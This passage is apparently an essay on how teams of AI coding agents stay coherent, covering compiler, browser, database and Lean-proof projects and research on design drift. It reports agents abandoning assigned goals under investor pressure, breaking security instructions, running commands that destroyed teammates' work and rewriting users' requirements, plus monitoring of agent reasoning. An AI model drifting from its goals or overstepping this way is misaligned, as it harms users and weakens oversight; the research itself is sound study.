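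The teams came from published frameworks that assign different roles to copies of one model. In MetaGPT, for example, a product manager writes the requirements, an architect plans the files and an engineer writes the code. The table shows the percentage of requirements met with two of the six models, and the cost per project with the first of those two.

| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Cost with Haiku 4.5 |
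|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 48.7% | 46.0% | $0.015 |
| GPT-Engineer (one agent) | 53.8% | 50.8% | $0.016 |
| Self-Collaboration (team) | 49.0% | 46.8% | $0.014 |
| MapCoder (team) | 49.6% | 47.7% | $0.099 |
| ChatDev (team) | 44.7% | 42.7% | $0.174 |
| MetaGPT (team) | 5.4% | 0.0% | $0.090 |

With Qwen2.5-70B, though, every team except MetaGPT did better than one model with one prompt, and ChatDev had the highest score of all. But the larger frameworks cost several times as much for little or no gain.

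Four experts also examined 360 of the finished projects for *code inconsistency*, which covers missing, conflicting or empty functions. Single models generally kept their code consistent, while teams often did not. Code inconsistency accounted for 44% of MetaGPT's failures. In more than 43% of those cases, the engineer agent had ignored the architect's file structure, so this problem caused at least 19% of all MetaGPT's failures. The product manager agent also tended to rewrite or shorten the user's requirements when it was supposed to repeat them.

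MetaGPT did so badly that its figures probably reflect faults in that framework more than problems with teams in general. The other teams are more useful for understanding what agents need to know. MapCoder showed its coding agent earlier projects that had little to do with the current one, and the agent's code became less consistent. ChatDev gave its coding agent only general guidance, and the agent left out required features. Teams that identified the main components before coding were better at building what the user had asked for. So a team has to give each agent the parts of the vision that matter to its work, without adding too much other material.

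These projects averaged only five requirements each, which favours a single model because it can refer to every function it has written when it writes the next. A browser is far too large for this, so the results don't show that one agent would have kept FastRender more consistent. The models tested are also old by the standards of December 2026.

### A compiler with tests instead of planners

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a team with no planners. Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They worked for two weeks in almost 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust that can compile the Linux operating system and pass 99% of most compiler test suites.

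Carlini's agents had equal status and used locks, much like the agents in Cursor's first design. Their locks may have caused less trouble because each one covered a single task, while Cursor's agents all needed the same lock. Each of Carlini's agents claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, and had to choose a different task only if another agent had already claimed that one.

The tests mostly defined the shared goal. Carlini specified a few design choices and put most of the effort into making the tests reliable, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could pick one. But compiling Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, while the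 new compiler handled only a random selection. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in that selection, so agents could work on different bugs again.

Tests don't show whether two agents have written the same function, so Carlini assigned one agent to find duplicates. Another reviewed the overall design and reorganised the code, and a third maintained the documentation. Cursor had dropped its integrator because every change had to wait for it, but Carlini's reviewers worked on code that had already been merged, so they didn't delay changes.

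Carlini judged the code quality reasonable but far below what an expert would produce. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, was more positive. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him calling the compiler a "competent textbook implementation". Following a textbook design may be part of why the team stayed coherent with so little planning. Textbooks divide compilers into the same standard stages, and every agent had the same model's knowledge of those stages, so the agents could follow a common design that nobody had written down for this project.

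Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke working parts. Carlini added stricter automatic checks, but still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations. The trouble came at about 100,000 lines, the same size at which McKinney's agents began to struggle. The design may have been deteriorating, but the easy features were also finished by then, so the remaining ones may just have been harder.

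### Larger and later teams

Agents have an easier job when the design already exists. In 2026, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic had them translate Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig into Rust. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 agents produced more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. At first the agents ran commands that undid everyone's unsaved work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code.

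The agents could use the old program as a guide to organising the new one, and an existing set of tests with a million assertions as a guide to how it should behave. Willison (2026) recounts that Sumner also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude change the process when something went wrong. Sumner became confident enough to adopt the translation partly because the new code matched the old so closely. The translation is good evidence that a large team can preserve an existing design, but not that it can create one.

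Cursor used a new design for its next experiment, described in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026). Teams of agents had to write a version of the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without its source code or internet access. They were not told about the test suite that Lin used to score them. Lin ran both the new system and the old one from the browser project on this task, using the same models.

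The main coordination failure in the old system was what Lin calls "split-brain design", where two planners unaware of each other build the same thing in different ways. Dividing the planning had let the project grow, but it also left several planners designing the same program. In the new system, planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it. The compiler checks that the reference is valid, but it can't check whether the code follows the decision.

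The new system also has several kinds of reviewer, an agent that settles conflicts between edits, and another that splits oversized files. All agents start with a short project guide that earlier agents wrote. The table compares the two systems. In the last two rows, the named model planned the work and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
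| Packages in the program (Grok 4.5) | 54 | 9 |
| Conflicting edits (Grok 4.5) | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Lines of code (Fable 5) | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code (Opus 4.8) | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The old system's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL. Lin stopped its run after less than two hours because conflicts were accelerating. The new system settled on nine packages early and ran for the full four hours.

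With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, so the test results don't reflect that one program was more than six times as long as the other. The extra length and the three SQL packages suggest that the old teams built many things more than once, though a shorter program isn't necessarily more coherent. Lin changed several parts of the system at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the shared design documents.

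## Machine-checked proofs of millions of lines

Tests check a program only on the inputs they use. A mathematical proof can be checked more thoroughly if it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. In 2026, AI agents wrote Lean proofs of more than ten million lines, spread over tens of thousands of files. The parts of such a proof must fit together logically for the final theorem to pass the check, but they don't have to follow a common design.

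### What Lean checks and what Mathlib adds

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author has to justify every step from the definition of "even" to the conclusion by the rules of logic, Lean's three standard axioms or something already proved. Authors who want to postpone a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then lets them continue but warns that the proof is incomplete until they have replaced every `sorry`.

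A small program called the kernel does the checking. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recommends in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) also running a proof through several independently written checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers in 2026, so Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

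How the author organised the code doesn't affect the result of these checks. Suppose one agent defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k, and another defines it as one that leaves no remainder when divided by 2. Both definitions are correct, but if the first agent proves that the sum of two even numbers is even, the second can't use the theorem directly until someone proves that the definitions are equivalent. A project that uses ten definitions of "even" instead of one needs at least nine such equivalence proofs before every agent can use every theorem.

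Mathlib, Lean's shared library, supplies common definitions of this kind. Its contributors took nine years to write its 2.3 million lines, and human experts check additions. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean becomes easier to use as more people contribute, because researchers can reuse the small results, or lemmas, that others have added to the library. This reuse depends on contributors building on the same definitions.

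### Proving the intended statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, which may not be the statement a reader has in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Mathlib, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Buzzard's two lines of code look like this theorem but allow any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is therefore false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

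A mismatch is harder to notice when the formal statement is true. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who heard that the paper came with Lean code might assume that the code matched the paper's main claim, though OpenAI never said so.

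Definitions can cause the same trouble. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of code in an AI-written library, including definitions of 26 exceptional groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He says the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

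Using the shared library also makes it easier to know what a theorem means. In July 2026, AI models found and formalised a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. The Lean file had 1,076 lines, and its main statement used only concepts from Mathlib. In another Xena post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes confirming the result in under five minutes and suggesting that it be submitted to Mathlib.

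### Fermat's Last Theorem in 60,000 files

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model wrote a version of it in Lean in eleven days. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", but no mathematics.

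Anthropic reports that in earlier, failed attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform on which all agents share one graph of theorem statements. Each statement is linked to the ones its proof relies on, so an agent can prove a theorem by assuming those statements while other agents prove them. Agents can also search plain-language descriptions of the statements to check whether one they need already exists.

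This resembles the shared design documents in Lin's second system, which were meant to stop two planners from building the same thing. The shared graph probably helped a great deal, but its separate effect is unknown. Anthropic says the successful run also used a new harness (the software that runs the agents), and it published no side-by-side comparison. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* nonetheless treats the platform as the only difference between failure and success.

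The platform checked one theorem at a time, so it could miss circular reasoning. If one agent proved A by assuming B, and another proved B by assuming A, both proofs would pass and neither theorem would be established. The final check therefore recompiled the whole tree and tested it for circular dependencies. Claude explained the platform's limitation in a message to the project's readers 25 minutes after the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. In the same message, Claude estimated that bringing everything into a single Lean environment would take about a week of "de-duplication work".

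Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, or about 18 per theorem. The proof runs to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The lemmas are local to the files that use them, and Prove2Me's descriptions cover the theorems, so an agent that needed a small fact may have had no easy way to find it among another agent's lemmas. Two agents could then prove the same fact separately, and Lean would accept both proofs. Nobody has published how often this happened.

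The way the code is split into files also reflects the division of labour. In an analysis of the code's performance, Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich thinks this is probably because Prove2Me gives each theorem its own file and separates statements from proofs, which is consistent with there being about two files per theorem. The layout suited agents working in parallel, but a person reading about one mathematical object may have to open many files.

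The agents reviewed each other's work, mostly to find out whether a statement was true before anyone spent time proving it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another caught the mistake by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Lean also detected some naming clashes. One file failed because Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for two unrelated things and the agent had made both available at once. But two names for the same thing cause no error, so neither the reviews nor Lean would have pushed the agents towards a common vocabulary.

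### Why the code is not in Mathlib

Buzzard had a personal interest in the result because he has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof of the same theorem. In *FLT* (2026), also on Xena, he reports compiling Anthropic's code, which he puts at 13.4 million lines. On a machine with 96 processor cores, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He also ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the code proves the right statement. The Next Web adds that he had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected these lines, about 100 in all, and found that they define a shortcut for writing proofs.

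These checks did not test whether the code would suit Mathlib, and Anthropic says it is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Buzzard also points to a shortage of reviewers. As of September 2026, Mathlib did not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers were reluctant to review AI-generated code because most such submissions had been poor. About 3,000 proposed changes were open, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Mathlib has grown by about 256,000 lines a year on average. At that pace, it would take 41 years to absorb the 10.5 million lines that aren't boilerplate.

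The code's absence from Mathlib is therefore weak evidence about its quality, since a well-designed contribution of that size would also have to wait. Buzzard described an earlier Lean proof, 1.2 million lines written by an OpenAI model, as "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent". He told Anthropic that AI-written work like the Fermat proof is now "robust enough to be built upon", because the later parts rest on many layers of earlier ones.

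*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* studies a much smaller proof, in which agents formalised Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. The theorem says that certain groups associated with an $n$-dimensional space are all zero above degree $n$. The work took 35 days and about $15,000 in model costs. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the result as 5,061 lines with no sorries and no extra axioms. This proof bears more directly on design than the larger proofs do, because the expert who reviewed it complained about the definitions and the file structure.

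The same developers' previous proof, of a theorem in another field, was 10,445 lines long, took 10 days and cost about $6,300. Each line of the Grothendieck proof cost about five times as much. Revising a proof to satisfy an expert could explain some of the difference, but the theorems and the agents also differed, so comparing the two projects can't isolate the cost of good design.

### The Riemann hypothesis in two sizes

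On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Unlike the Fermat project, this was new mathematics, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

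The certification answers four questions that Buzzard had posed eight days earlier:

- **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
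- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the check were identical to the official ones. Without this comparison, someone could have changed a definition and proved a different theorem under the same name. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and ran a separate checker on the 1.48 million definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. The checker found no errors.

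Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewrite in two editions. Claude wrote all the code. Both editions prove the same theorems as the original, and the compact one passed every check Rubinstein ran.

| Version | Lines of code | Files | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 175,187 | |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 801 | 57 times |
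| Compact edition | 76,000 | 792 | 224 times |

The last row reflects several changes made at once, so it doesn't measure only how much the original repeated itself. Jay (2026) describes these changes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Sernau says he replaced defined terms with their full definitions, which turned the nested files into one long, flat proof. This let him simplify steps across file boundaries before packing the result back into definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that made the original's work on Vandiver's conjecture unnecessary.

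Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems never used. They could remove at most about 8%, and their reduced version never compiled. The rest was in use, at least in the sense that something else referred to it. The volunteers also found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the tools for it, including mature theories that Mathlib lacked. Even that 6.6% is about 1.1 million lines, nearly 15 times as long as the whole compact edition. The compact edition must therefore have shortened the argument as well as the background theory. Nobody has published how much of the saving came from removing repetition, writing steps more briefly or finding easier mathematics.

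The exact ratio is also uncertain, because Sernau puts the original at about 15 million lines, which would make the compact edition 197 times shorter. The readable edition is easier to study because it has more explanation and a clearer structure, although its code is four times as long.

### Does a finished proof need a shared style?

A theorem needs no further work once someone has proved it, whereas a browser's users will ask for new features. If a proof's only purpose is to certify that the theorem is true, it doesn't matter whether its files share a vocabulary or are pleasant to read. Anthropic's agents had one line of Lean as their goal, and they met it. Their code fits poorly with Mathlib, but the vision they were given didn't require it to fit.

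This is a good defence of the Fermat proof as a certificate. Buzzard says that the proof follows the early literature and adds nothing mathematically, and he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound. But the defence applies less well to the thousands of supporting theorems, which other mathematicians could use. Anthropic's agents proved the deepest of them only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem required. Anyone who needs another case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem would have to go back to the literature and formalise more of it. Buzzard's own project also aims to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, and the certificate does neither.

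People began extending the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days, contrary to the premise that nobody would. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a round-up of reactions, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers, which so far reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on the original proof, Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide, but leaves one of the necessary bounds unproved.

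These efforts also support a weaker form of the defence, that the design can wait. Only one of Alpöge's files had comments, yet Claude and a few researchers rewrote all of the code in less than a week once there was a reason to. An outsider using a $100 ChatGPT subscription and a single agent reported being about 70% of the way through a short version, at 35,000 lines, when Sernau's appeared. If rewriting takes so little time and money, it may be sensible to get a correct proof first and worry about its structure only if people want to build on it.

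Lean makes this strategy much safer than it would be for most software, because Sernau could replace whole arguments and still confirm that the new code proved the same theorems. Cursor could not do the same with FastRender, because no complete formal specification for a browser exists. A team that rewrote FastRender to tidy up its design would have to rely on tests, and would discover any errors the tests missed only when a page looked wrong.

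## Whether drift is a separate failure that oversight should target

Ordinary programs have nothing like Lean to protect their design, so people have to notice when agents depart from it. They mostly do this by reviewing each change as a *diff*, a list of the lines added and removed. *Beyond the 'Diff'*, an April 2026 proposal, argues that a program can lose its design under this kind of review because each diff can look fine alone while the departures add up.

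### The agentic entropy proposal

*Beyond the 'Diff'* calls this process *agentic entropy*. Agents make changes that work locally, but over many runs the program moves away from its intended architecture. The code accumulates *agentic technical debt*, such as duplicated logic and parts that no longer fit together. People accumulate *cognitive debt*: they understand less of the program because agents change it faster than they can follow. They then notice fewer departures from the architecture, so the problem reinforces itself.

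An agent that sees only part of a program may choose a textbook solution that ignores the program's rules. It may also remove an ugly delay or a seemingly redundant check that someone added to prevent a rare fault. Reviewers who receive more changes than they can read may start approving them without much thought.

The proposed remedy adds three parts to ordinary review:

- A person writes the program's architectural rules in a form that software can read, and the agent has to relate its plans to them.
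- Monitoring software records the agent's reasoning, each tool it uses and the result.
- The software turns this record into a graph of the agent's steps, which reviewers read alongside the diff. If they can't reconstruct the main steps themselves, that is a sign of cognitive debt.

The example is a web application in which all database access has to go through one data-access module:

1. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue with a cache, which keeps recent results in memory.
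2. The agent adds the cache to the controller, the code that answers requests, and fills it by querying the database directly from there.
3. The program compiles, passes its tests and responds faster. The diff shows only a new import and a query.
4. The monitoring software has recorded the agent's plan to query the database from the controller because this is quicker.
5. A detector compares the plan with the rule about the data-access module, and the graph marks the step for a reviewer.

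This is an illustration rather than an experiment, so nobody knows how many departures the detector would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. It is also an odd example, because the fault is visible in a single diff. A static checker with the same rule would reject the import without needing any record of the agent's reasoning.

A better example is two agents that write separate date-formatting functions a month apart. Each diff looks reasonable, and the conflict appears only when someone compares them. Monitoring might help if the second agent's record showed that it never searched for an existing function.

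### Other failures with similar names

AI safety researchers already use the word "drift" for an agent that moves away from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this *goal drift* by having models manage a simulated investment fund. An agent might be instructed to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, then receive news articles and emails from investors that encourage it to pursue profit. None of these messages includes an instruction to change its goal.

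The researchers compared the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable stocks with pressure ($\phi_e$) and without it ($\phi_b$):

$$\text{goal drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions stated a goal of maximising profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Scores fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

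Newer models drift less under this pressure, but they can pick up drift from other models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and could see its transcript, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Agents that copy poor patterns from a repository do something similar with code instead of a transcript.

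In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to design. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order, so later tasks were not systematically harder. In one experiment, the instruction file contained an instruction not to recheck users' login tokens, to save time, while the code contained comments in favor of rechecking them for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run.

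In another experiment, the file told agents to write passwords directly into the code to make testing easier. Two of the three models broke this rule more often as the work went on, even when there were no comments opposing it. An AI judge that looked for deliberate violations did not find the same pattern, so the agents may have failed to apply the rule rather than chosen to break it. That would be drift from a written constraint without a change of goal, and a design could decay in the same way even if every agent still meant to follow it.

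In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, in which a model's errors are erratic. They ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into the square of the average offset and the variance, as in the button example. *Error-incoherence* is the variance's share of the total error. It would be 0 for button set A, 1 for B and 0.36 for C.

Models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

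If a team has ten agents build ten screens separately, this randomness would be one source of scatter among the screens. But Hägele and colleagues measured variation between repeated attempts at one task, and their score doesn't depend on the order of the attempts, so it can't show whether the tenth screen is further from the design than the first.

An agent can also drift within a single task. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) compared 16,758 runs of coding agents with the known correct fixes. In 914 runs with one agent program, the agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. The paper classed 39.7% of these as *coherence collapse*, meaning that the agent either overwrote an edit that was close to the correct one, or edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived.

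In five of the 914 runs, the agent wrote exactly the correct fix and then destroyed it. When the researchers submitted those earlier versions, all five passed the tests, but the researchers needed the correct answer to find them. *Coherence Collapse*, a summary page from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes the subject as the gap between local progress and final success. Ordinary tests catch this failure because the finished artifact is wrong, whereas both artifacts in the example of the two date functions would pass.

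### Three tests for a separate failure

Drift from a design deserves its own oversight if it passes these tests:

1. Each artifact can pass its own checks while the set fails.
2. Scores for single artifacts don't predict how well the set holds together.
3. It needs a different remedy from the one that improves single artifacts.

In some of the cases, artifacts passed their checks but were still inconsistent. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the functions that agents rewrote passed every existing test, but some broke unwritten conventions for handling bad input, and later work on them failed more often. All the phone apps in MobileForge compiled, but their navigation bars could differ from page to page.

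The best evidence that following requests well doesn't predict consistency comes from the picture stories of Hao and colleagues. Image systems that followed each new request about equally well differed widely in keeping an object's current look. Drift isn't always a separate failure, though. Most of the points lost in *Constraint Decay* came from services that didn't work, which ordinary tests catch.

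The third test gives mixed results. In Ren and colleagues' design projects, agents missed individual constraints at a steady rate, so the natural remedy is to check every file more carefully. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), better instructions gave agents a cleaner start but barely slowed the decline. But Chapados and colleagues kept erosion flat by measuring the code as the agents worked.

A set can also pass all three tests without drifting. If ten agents each choose their own date format at the start, the program will be incoherent but won't get any worse. The evidence that sets need their own checks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they decay over time.

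### Is it only technical debt?

The idea that software decays is much older than coding agents. *Beyond the 'Diff'* cites Manny Lehman's laws of software evolution, under which programs grow more complex unless people work to maintain their structure. In 1992, Dewayne Perry and Alexander Wolf distinguished *erosion*, when changes violate an architecture, from *drift*, when developers are insensitive to it. According to the proposal, though, agents speed up decay because they work fast and see little of the program at once.

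If that is right, projects should decay faster after they adopt agents. Larsen and Moghaddam's *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of doing so, from six months before adoption to six months after. It counted four architectural smells, including circular dependencies and oversized packages. The number of smells rose by 1.1%, well within the margin of error, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because the amount of code grew.

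Results are worse inside functions. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis of projects adopting agents found about 39% higher complexity and 18% more warnings from static checkers. The two results are compatible, since a long, tangled function need not create a circular dependency. Six months may also be too short for architecture to deteriorate. Neither study compared the code with the architecture its maintainers wanted.

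*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* compares code with a stated plan. Ghimire and Damian collected 184 rules from the instruction files of 115 projects, each about which parts of a program may import which others. They then checked the later commits that touched the code these rules cover.

| Commits | Number checked | Confirmed new violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With signs of agent help | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
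| Other | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

With only 14 violations, the difference could easily be due to chance. When Ghimire and Damian compared commits within the same projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high with agents, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 10.2. They estimate that a firm answer would require about 54,000 commits. Agents may also have helped with some commits that show no visible sign of it.

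So far, explicit import rules seem to hold up well once a project follows them. Most of the mismatch between rules and code was there from the start, because 33 of the 184 rules described the architecture the team wanted and were already broken on the day someone wrote them. In 26 of those cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

### Human teams, obedience and better models

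People also let designs decay. In SlopCodeBench, erosion rose in about half of the human projects. An industrial study by Buckley and colleagues, which Ghimire and Damian cite, found that teams had removed fewer than half of the architectural violations four months after detecting them. Architects often changed the architectural model instead of the code.

This is a good reason to compare agents with human teams before blaming agents for drift, and to start with the controls those teams already use. Drift still needs attention, because if agents make ten times as many changes and each is as likely to harm the design as a human change, the harm will accumulate ten times as fast.

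A more serious objection is that drift is just weak instruction following, which is true of some cases, such as an agent that was told to use the data-access module and didn't. But two agents can follow every instruction they receive and still format dates differently if nobody told them which format to use. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) calls these cases non-compliance and underspecification, respectively, and only the first goes away if agents become perfectly obedient.

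Instruction-following is only loosely linked even to goal drift, where the instructions are explicit. Menon and colleagues gave models a system instruction and a contradictory user instruction. Qwen3-235B followed the system instruction more reliably than most models but often drifted in the other experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it poorly but drifted less.

Limited context probably matters too, since an agent can't match a function it has never seen. A model that could keep a whole program in context would avoid many duplicates, but it would still have to detect conflicts between distant passages. The story benchmarks show that models miss such conflicts in texts they wrote themselves. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one of the two kinds of coherence collapse did not depend on run length.

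Better models may remove the problem, but the evidence is mixed. Newer models drift from their goals less often in the original tests. On SlopCodeBench they repeat themselves less than their predecessors, but GPT-6 Astra's code was more eroded than GPT-5.5's. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby found that more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly connected code, and that detailed prompts did not prevent this. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

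People also give better models bigger jobs. A model that keeps a 10,000-line program coherent will soon be working on a million-line one, so its failures may occur in larger projects instead of disappearing.

### Rule checks and AI reviewers

Some companies already check whole codebases for departures from a design. *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how its teams combine static checkers with AI judges. The checkers find structural violations, such as a forbidden import, and the judges look for violations in what the code means. Models then help fix the violations.

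Thoughtworks advises teams to keep these fixes small and to check that each one improves the program. It also warns that a first scan can produce a long list of violations that someone has to sort, as one would expect if many rules are broken from the start. It rates the technique "Assess", meaning it is worth exploring, and gives no figures for its effect.

Sharma measured how well automatic checks enforce written rules. Sharma's system, ContextCov, turns an instruction file into small programs that block forbidden commands, search the code for forbidden patterns and check which modules import which. An AI judge handles rules that no program can test, but it only issues warnings. An agent that breaks a rule receives a message naming the rule and, if the fault is in the code, the line where it occurs.

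The experiment used 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. One group had only the instruction file. A second also received comments from an AI critic, Claude Opus 4.5, and a third received messages from the automatic checks. Each kind of feedback could run for up to five rounds.

| Method | Fixes with no detected violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
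| With AI critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| With automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The 88.3% overstates compliance, because Sharma measured it with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback. People reviewed a sample of the violations those checks had flagged in the existing code and judged only 83% to be real. The gain in bugs fixed was measured independently of the checks and is statistically significant, so enforcing the rules at least did no harm.

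The critic's poor result needs confirming. Sharma reports the same figures for the critic's fixes under the automatic checks and under the critic's own review (151 of 300 without violations, and an average of 1.01 violations each), so one set may be a copying error. Each task also started from a fresh copy of the project, so the experiment measured compliance in single changes and did not measure drift over many.

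An AI reviewer needs to know the design before it can check work against it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted errors in five functions that broke only the conventions of a particular field. For example, one function calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year. Without a specification, AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model did the review. Five functions are too few to give a reliable average, but the results show that a capable reviewer can miss an error completely when it hasn't been told the rule.

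A reviewer that isn't given a design may impose its own. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make 60 successive changes to one part of a web application, ten times under each of five conditions. The conditions were a plain request, a prompt for well-structured code, an automatic quality gate, a prompt containing the formula for the structural score, and a second agent that reviewed each change.

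The agents did this in two frameworks. In Spring, they added each new rule to an existing function, while in OfficeFloor, which Sagenschneider develops, they made each rule a separate function in a chain. Prompts and the quality gate changed how complexity was distributed in the Spring version but hardly affected OfficeFloor. Only the AI reviewer changed the distribution in OfficeFloor, concentrating more of the complexity in fewer places.

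Nobody had given the reviewer an architecture to protect, so it applied its own idea of what belongs together. The result may have been better, since Sagenschneider's measures of comprehension, cost and time all favoured the more concentrated code. But a team that chose OfficeFloor because it keeps rules separate would have lost some of that separation through review. Agents implemented each new rule correctly more than 99% of the time, but in most comparisons they broke earlier behaviour more often with the interventions than with the plain request.

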